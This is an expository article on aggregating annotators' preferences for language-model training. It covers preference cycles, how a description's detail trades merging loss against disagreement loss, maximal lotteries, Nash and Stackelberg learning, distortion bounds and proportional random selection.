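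Hiding the cycle removes the disagreement loss but increases the total loss. More generally, if the reward can be any function of the description, adding a feature while keeping the existing ones never raises the lowest achievable total loss, because the reward need not depend on the new feature.

The disagreement loss can be positive even without a cycle, when the percentages don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

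### What the lower bound shows

Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the disagreement loss, using the fact that reward differences around any three answers add up to zero. If the log-odds of the merged shares add up to something else, the model's errors must add up to that total, and the sum of their squares is smallest when the three errors are equal. Suppose the merged share and the prediction for each pair lie between η and 1 − η. An error of *a* in a pair's log-odds then gives a loss of at least η(1 − η)*a*²/2 nats for that pair. In the even cycle, where every majority is two thirds, each error is log 2, so the lower bound is 0.053 nats. The actual loss is 0.057 nats.

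Merging can keep this minimum low by hiding cycles, but a more detailed description eventually reveals them. Suppose every majority in a cycle is at least 50% + 2δ. If merging changes each share by at most δ, every majority is still at least 50% + δ, so the cycle remains visible. Dong and colleagues use this to prove that

frequency of visible cycles ≥ frequency of actual cycles − (3/δ²) × *e*,

where *e* is the mean squared difference between the true and merged shares. Both frequencies refer to three randomly drawn answers and give each cycle a weight of at most 1/4. As the description becomes more detailed, *e* can only fall, so the right-hand side can only rise, and the lower bound on the disagreement loss rises with it.

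This bound is uninformative for coarse descriptions. The majorities in a cycle of three can't all exceed two thirds, which limits δ to 1/12 and makes 3/δ² at least 432. Even if every three answers formed such a cycle, the bound would be positive only once merging changed the shares by less than about 2.4 percentage points (as a root mean square). If 1% of triples formed one, the change would have to be below 0.24 points. The theorem therefore guarantees the return of cycles only for nearly complete descriptions.

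The disagreement loss doesn't have to rise at every step, because merging can also create cycles. Suppose all annotators rank nine answers the same way, from 9 (best) to 1 (worst), and the description sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Answers | Beats | Share of pairings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 4, 2 | Y | 5 of 9 |
| Y | 8, 6, 1 | Z | 5 of 9 |
| Z | 7, 5, 3 | X | 5 of 9 |

The groups form a cycle even though everyone has the same ranking. The disagreement loss is zero when the description merges all nine answers, positive when it sorts them into three groups, and can be made arbitrarily close to zero when the model can tell all nine apart. Merging can't create a cycle like this if every annotator ranks the answers in each group next to one another, as they might with paraphrases.

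### Tests on jokes, sushi and dialogues

Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on synthetic data and three real datasets. For the synthetic data, they simulated several types of annotators whose preferences combined a consistent ranking, a cyclic part that differed between types, and random noise. They gave each item a random string of bits and varied how many of them the reward model could use.

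| Dataset | Original judgments | How they became pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Jester | people's ratings of jokes | comparing the ratings |
| Sushi | people's rankings of types of sushi | converting the rankings into win rates |
| MT-Bench | human evaluations of multi-turn dialogues with language models | already pairwise |

For the real datasets, a pretrained language model described each joke, sushi type or dialogue response as a list of numbers, and Dong and colleagues varied the length of the lists. In the experiments, longer descriptions reduced the merging loss and increased the disagreement loss, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate length. They found similar patterns for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

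The intermediate minimum is weaker evidence for coarse descriptions than it appears. In the synthetic data, each longer description contains all the shorter ones, so the lowest achievable total can't rise with length. If the measured total rises, the cause must be how the scores were fitted or how the loss was estimated. For example, gradient descent may have stopped too early. In the experiments on direct preference optimisation, Dong and colleagues didn't refit the scores at each length. They averaged a fixed model's implicit rewards within each group of merged answers, so those totals don't show the lowest total each description could achieve.

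A shorter description could still help in practice by keeping a reward model from memorising chance patterns in a small sample. Testing this would require measuring the loss on new comparisons, but Dong and colleagues estimated it on the full real datasets.

Jokes and sushi are useful for studying how tastes combine, because many people judge the same items. R Documentation's *Jester Dataset* describes a release with about 1.8 million ratings of 100 jokes by 24,983 people, and its *Sushi rankings* describes complete rankings of ten types of sushi by 5,000 people. But which sushi is best is a matter of taste, whereas annotators of language models often agree that one answer to a factual question is wrong. These annotators also see only a few of the possible answers. A description computed from a sushi's name may not reflect how it tastes, so merging may combine items that people consider very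 different. MT-Bench is closer than either dataset to the feedback that developers use.

Other votes on language models suggest that cycles account for little of the loss there. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analysed 15,001 votes, covering 74 pairings of 32 models, from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Xing used a method from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) to split the log-odds into a part that a single score per model can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations with sampling noise but no real cyclic part. Noise alone would rarely produce a remainder this large (*p* = 0.008).

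Even so, the best single score lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise. With an even cycle of three, the loss would be about 60 times that adjusted figure. Xing's analysis merges all of a model's answers to all prompts, a description so coarse that it could miss large cycles among individual answers. Xing also warns that pooling votes across prompts and annotators can create cyclic patterns.

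### Training the description and the reward together

Developers usually train a reward model's description of answers together with the final step that computes the reward. Dong and colleagues show that this joint training is not guaranteed to find a good balance between the two losses. They model training in rounds. Each round fits the description and the reward to comparisons between the language model's current answers, then makes high-reward answers more common. The next round starts from this new mix.

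The shift in answers can make either problem worse. The mean squared error from merging grows if the pairs with large merging errors also tend to have high rewards. Cycles become more frequent if the answers in them have high rewards. Fitting the reward to the current answers does not control either effect. In a simulation of ten rounds, the merging loss and the total excess loss grew, while the disagreement loss rose or fell depending on the length of the description.

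Dong and colleagues also prove that the process can settle only when all the answers the language model still gives have the same reward. If the description in the headache example always records only tone, answer A becomes more common in every round until almost nothing else is left, even though 60% of annotators prefer C to A.

This last result depends on changes accumulating from round to round. With the usual penalty for moving too far from the original language model, training can settle while the answers still have different rewards.

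### Whose distinctions count

When a description hides a cycle, the annotators still disagree. If the headache description records only the warning, all three answers get the same reward and the disagreement loss is zero. Yet 80% of annotators prefer the friendly answer to the plain one when neither contains a warning, so a developer who looked only at the loss might wrongly conclude that annotators had no conflict, or no preferences at all. Halpern and colleagues argue more broadly that combining conflicting judgments into one reward score fixes the trade-offs between values while obscuring how they were resolved.

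A missing feature can also make the reward model attribute the preferences it records to the wrong feature. If the description contains only the tone, a vote for C over A counts as a vote for a plain tone. But two thirds of the people who cast that vote want the warning and like a friendly tone. Their votes lower the reward for friendliness without raising the reward for warnings. The model does represent the main concern of annotators who care most about tone.

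Some distinctions should be removed. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that these differences harm training. Merging two answers loses no information about preferences if annotators are evenly split between them and each does equally well against every other answer. However, merging paraphrases doesn't stop them from distorting the rewards, because every comparison involving a paraphrase still counts when the reward model is fitted.

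An even split between two answers doesn't show that they are equally good. Half of the annotators may strongly prefer one and half the other. Xing points out that annotators may also split evenly because an important difference, such as a subtle error, is hard to notice. If a developer treats such answers as equivalent, the reward model can't learn the difference even from annotators who do notice it.

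The average loss doesn't reliably show which distinctions matter, because it weights them by how often they affect a comparison rather than by how serious the consequences are. Suppose 1% of comparisons are between a safe answer and a dangerous one, and 90% of annotators choose the safe one. A description that merges the two adds less than 0.004 nats to the average loss, about a twentieth of the increase from ignoring tone in the headache example.

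## Keeping the cycle and choosing answers at random

Developers can also accept a majority cycle and have the language model choose among the answers at random, so they don't have to exclude any rankings or merge any answers. In 1965, Germain Kreweras proposed a way to set the probabilities, and in 1984 Peter Fishburn, who devised the alternating scheme, studied it in detail.

A lottery gives each alternative a probability. To compare two lotteries, we draw one alternative from each and ask a randomly chosen voter which they prefer. A lottery is maximal if, against every other lottery, its draw is at least as likely to be preferred as the other lottery's draw. In symbols, let *M*(*x*, *y*) be the share of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the share who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery *p* is maximal if, for every lottery *q*, the sum of *p*(*x*)*q*(*y*)*M*(*x*, *y*) over all pairs is at least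 zero.

### The lottery for an unequal cycle

Suppose 25% of annotators rank three answers ABC, 40% rank them BCA and 35% rank them CAB. A beats B with 60%, B beats C with 65%, and C beats A with 75%. (These shares can't add up to more than 200%, because a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities.)

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the probabilities of the three answers. A maximal lottery never loses on average to any single answer, and it ties with itself, so if it uses all three answers, it must tie with each of them. Against A, the lottery loses by 20 points when it draws B and wins by 50 when it draws C, so 50*c* = 20*b*. Against B, it wins by 20 points when it draws A and loses by 30 when it draws C, so 20*a* = 30*c*. This gives probabilities of 30% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C.

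Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the lowest probability although it wins the largest majority, because its large margin over A raises the probability of B, the answer that beats C. A reward model would rank C first because its Borda score is 55%, compared with 52.5% for B and 42.5% for A.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it, because any lottery that sometimes draws another alternative loses to the Condorcet winner on those draws and ties on the rest.

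Brandl, Brandt and Seedig explain in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and that the lottery is unique when the number of voters is odd. They also report that in simulations with up to 30 alternatives, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four alternatives on average.

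### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Adding a paraphrase of C to an even cycle can make a reward model score B highest, but it doesn't give B this advantage in a maximal lottery. If annotators like C and its paraphrase equally, the lottery still chooses A and B with probability one third each, and C and its paraphrase share the remaining third.

Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only method that meets two consistency conditions, given some basic requirements such as continuity. The first condition is that two separate groups of voters who would choose the same lottery also choose it when they vote together. The second is that adding variants of one alternative doesn't change the probabilities of the others, and that the variants divide the remaining probability as they would if they were the only options. No method without randomness meets both. Brandl and colleagues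 describe an electorate only by the share of voters with each ranking, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends their proof to a finite number of individual voters.

Halpern and colleagues point out that the protection doesn't cover near-duplicates. Suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer A to B, so the lottery always chooses A. We then add a slight rewording of A. 50.1% prefer the rewording to A, but 50.1% prefer B to the rewording. The three answers now form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability rises from zero to a third.

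### Nash learning

A computer can quickly find a maximal lottery over a short list of alternatives by linear programming, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train the model towards such a lottery instead.

A preference model can replace the reward model. It takes two answers and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't score each answer separately. In each training step, the language model writes one answer and a rival version of it writes another. If the preference model estimates that more than half of people prefer the language model's answer, training makes that answer more likely. Otherwise, training makes it less likely.

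The aim is a Nash equilibrium, here a model that no rival beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is the population's maximal lottery if indifference counts as half a vote for each answer. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the result only approximates the maximal lottery.

Nash learning reacts less abruptly than reward training to small changes in a nearly even cycle. If 33% of annotators rank the answers ABC, 33% BCA and 34% CAB, C gets the highest reward. If 1% of annotators switch from CAB to ABC, A gets the highest reward instead. Strong training would then switch the model from always giving C to always giving A, but each probability in the maximal lottery would change by at most two percentage points.

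How often annotators compare each pair also matters less. With unlimited data, the share of people who prefer one answer to another doesn't depend on how many other comparisons the dataset contains. But if annotators never compare A with C, the preference model's prediction for that pair is still a guess.

### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues have two models choose in sequence, as in the games studied by the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. One model, the Leader, gives an answer. The other, the Follower, sees it and replies with the answer that beats it by the most. The Leader anticipates this and chooses the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. In the unequal cycle, A's worst result is 25% of the votes, B's is 40% and C's is 35%, so the Leader chooses B and the Follower replies with A.

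The table compares the three methods when there is no penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Method | Even cycle | Unequal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training | equal rewards, so no answer is favoured | always C |
| Nash learning | each answer a third of the time | A 30%, B 50%, C 20% |
| Stackelberg learning | any first answer, then the one that beats it | B, then A |

The Follower is useful when people can ask for another answer. In an even cycle, a user who asks a Nash-trained model three times has a 70% chance of seeing their favourite. With a Leader and a Follower, the user always sees all three answers in three attempts. But the Follower improves answers for the majority, not for the person asking. In the unequal cycle, the 40% of users who rank the answers BCA get their favourite first and their least favourite second. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Follower can't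 improve on it, so asking again produces the same answer.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model on preferences estimated from human ratings. According to their preference model, the Leader's answers were about as good as those of a Nash-trained model, and people would prefer the Follower's answer to the Leader's 60.5% of the time. With a larger model, the Follower also did better than the Leader on a benchmark of general answer quality, but it was less accurate at following precise instructions (62%, compared with 72% for the Leader).

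### How much average benefit each method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by the average utility they give users. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, taken for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best possible average.

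They make these assumptions:

- Each user's utility for each answer lies between 0 and 1.
- Each user chooses between two answers at random, following a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards are that user's own utilities multiplied by λ. The larger λ is, the more reliably users choose the better answer.
- There is a single prompt, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and the model can learn any probabilities for the answers.

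The table gives the bounds for large λ. The second column applies when the model may move only a limited distance from its original behaviour. Its bounds are relative to the best model within that distance.

| Method | No limit on change | Limited change |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about λ/2 | about λ/2 |
| Reward training | between about λ and λ²/4 | grows at least exponentially with λ |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least about λ/2 | at least about λ/2 |

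The exact bound for Nash learning is (λ/2)(1 + *e*^−λ)/(1 − *e*^−λ), and no method can guarantee less when each user makes one comparison. With λ = 5, a user chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5.

Some loss is unavoidable because votes don't fully reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose λ is 5 and 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for A, and the majority often votes for A by mistake, so A ties almost exactly with every other answer. A has an average utility of 0.20 and each other answer has 0.08, but a method that sees only one comparison per user can't tell which answer is A.

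The proof for Nash learning relies on the trained model getting at least half of the votes against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average utility. A model with much lower average utility couldn't do that. Reward training only ensures that an answer does well against a typical rival, so its proof has to compare both the chosen answer and the best one with that rival, and each comparison weakens the bound by another factor.

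The exponential loss occurs when most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. Suppose that answer is C, and the model's practical choice is between A and B. The rewards of A and B then depend mainly on how each compares with C. A tiny group of enthusiasts can give B the better record against C, even though A is worth more on average. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be this large when the compared answers come from the original model. If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of reward training can be unlimited even for a fixed λ.

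These are worst cases over all populations, with or without cycles, so they don't show that Nash learning benefits users more in a typical case. The measure also requires comparing utilities between people, which Arrow rejected. Because it is a ratio, it depends on which utility level is set to zero. If every answer were worth 0.5 more to everyone, the differences between answers would stay the same but the ratios would shrink.

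### What randomness costs

Two users who ask the same question may get different answers, and so may one user who asks twice. Brandl and colleagues expect people to accept lotteries for small, repeated decisions, such as where coworkers eat lunch, but they consider lotteries highly controversial for electing a president. Questions to a chatbot range from dinner ideas to medical advice, where inconsistent answers could be harmful. Random choice also doesn't satisfy the majority, since in the unequal cycle at least 60% of annotators prefer some particular other answer to whichever one the user gets.

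If users will get different answers anyway, developers could base the differences on users' preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn several reward models or adjust one to each user. They warn, however, that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

Nash learning also leaves developers without a score to inspect. A preference model predicts how an answer compares with a given rival, but not how good it is by itself. Averaging an answer's results over a fixed set of rivals gives a Borda score again. Comparing answers with the trained model's own output doesn't help, because every answer that a maximal lottery uses scores exactly 50% against that lottery.

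Training is harder because the model's opponent changes as the model learns. When preferences form a cycle, a model trained against its current self may learn to give A, then switch to C, which beats A, then to B, which beats C. The average of all the versions approaches the equilibrium, but developers would have to store every version. Munos and colleagues instead train the model against a mixture of its current and original versions, and prove that the latest version then converges to the equilibrium. Their proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer directly, which isn't possible in a large language model.

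Munos and colleagues tested models trained this way on writing summaries. Another language model preferred one version to a reward-trained model 60% of the time, but versions trained with other settings did worse than the reward-trained model. The researchers don't treat this as a fair comparison, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality.

A maximal lottery protects minorities only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, the model always gives that answer, as it would after strong reward training.

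### Giving each favourite its share

The opposite extreme, called random dictatorship, is to pick a voter at random and choose that voter's favourite, so an answer with 50.1% support is chosen with probability 50.1%. Every voter has the same chance of being picked, and nobody gains by misreporting their preferences.

Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to choose a random annotator's favourite answer. Suppose half of annotators rank the answers ABC and half rank them CBA. Every pairwise vote is a tie, and the favourites are A and C. If half instead rank them BAC and half CAB, every vote is still a tie, but the favourites are B and C.

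Kim and colleagues therefore approximate it. People whose favourite is A choose A in every comparison, so their share can't be larger than A's lowest share of the votes against any rival. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this upper limit. In the unequal cycle, the limits are 25%, 40% and 35%. They add up to 100%, so they are also the probabilities, and they equal the true shares of first choices. When every vote among three answers is a tie, each limit is 50% and each answer gets a probability of one third, even if one of them is nobody's favourite.

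In general, an answer's probability is at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the limits. Developers can compute that sum from the comparisons, so they know how close to proportional the result must be. Kim and colleagues prove several constraints on what is possible:

- No method can always choose a Condorcet winner and also guarantee some probability to every answer that is somebody's favourite.
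- With *m* answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every answer more than 2/*m* of its proportional share in all cases.
- Under their method, a group that makes up a share *w* of annotators can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2 by misreporting.

The method has a setting that shifts probability towards the answers with the highest limits. At the extreme of this setting, the method always chooses the answer whose worst defeat is smallest, which is also the Leader's choice in Stackelberg learning. This answer is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

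Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The table shows how often people preferred the recommended film to a random one. It also shows the lowest ratio, across all the films, of a film's probability of being recommended to its share of first choices.

| Method | Preferred to a random film | Lowest share of proportional probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training | 77.8% | 0 |
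| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 0.49 |

Proportionality depends only on first choices, not on how much everyone else dislikes an answer. If one annotator in ten likes a dangerous answer best, a proportional model must sometimes give it. A maximal lottery never picks that answer if a safe one beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote.
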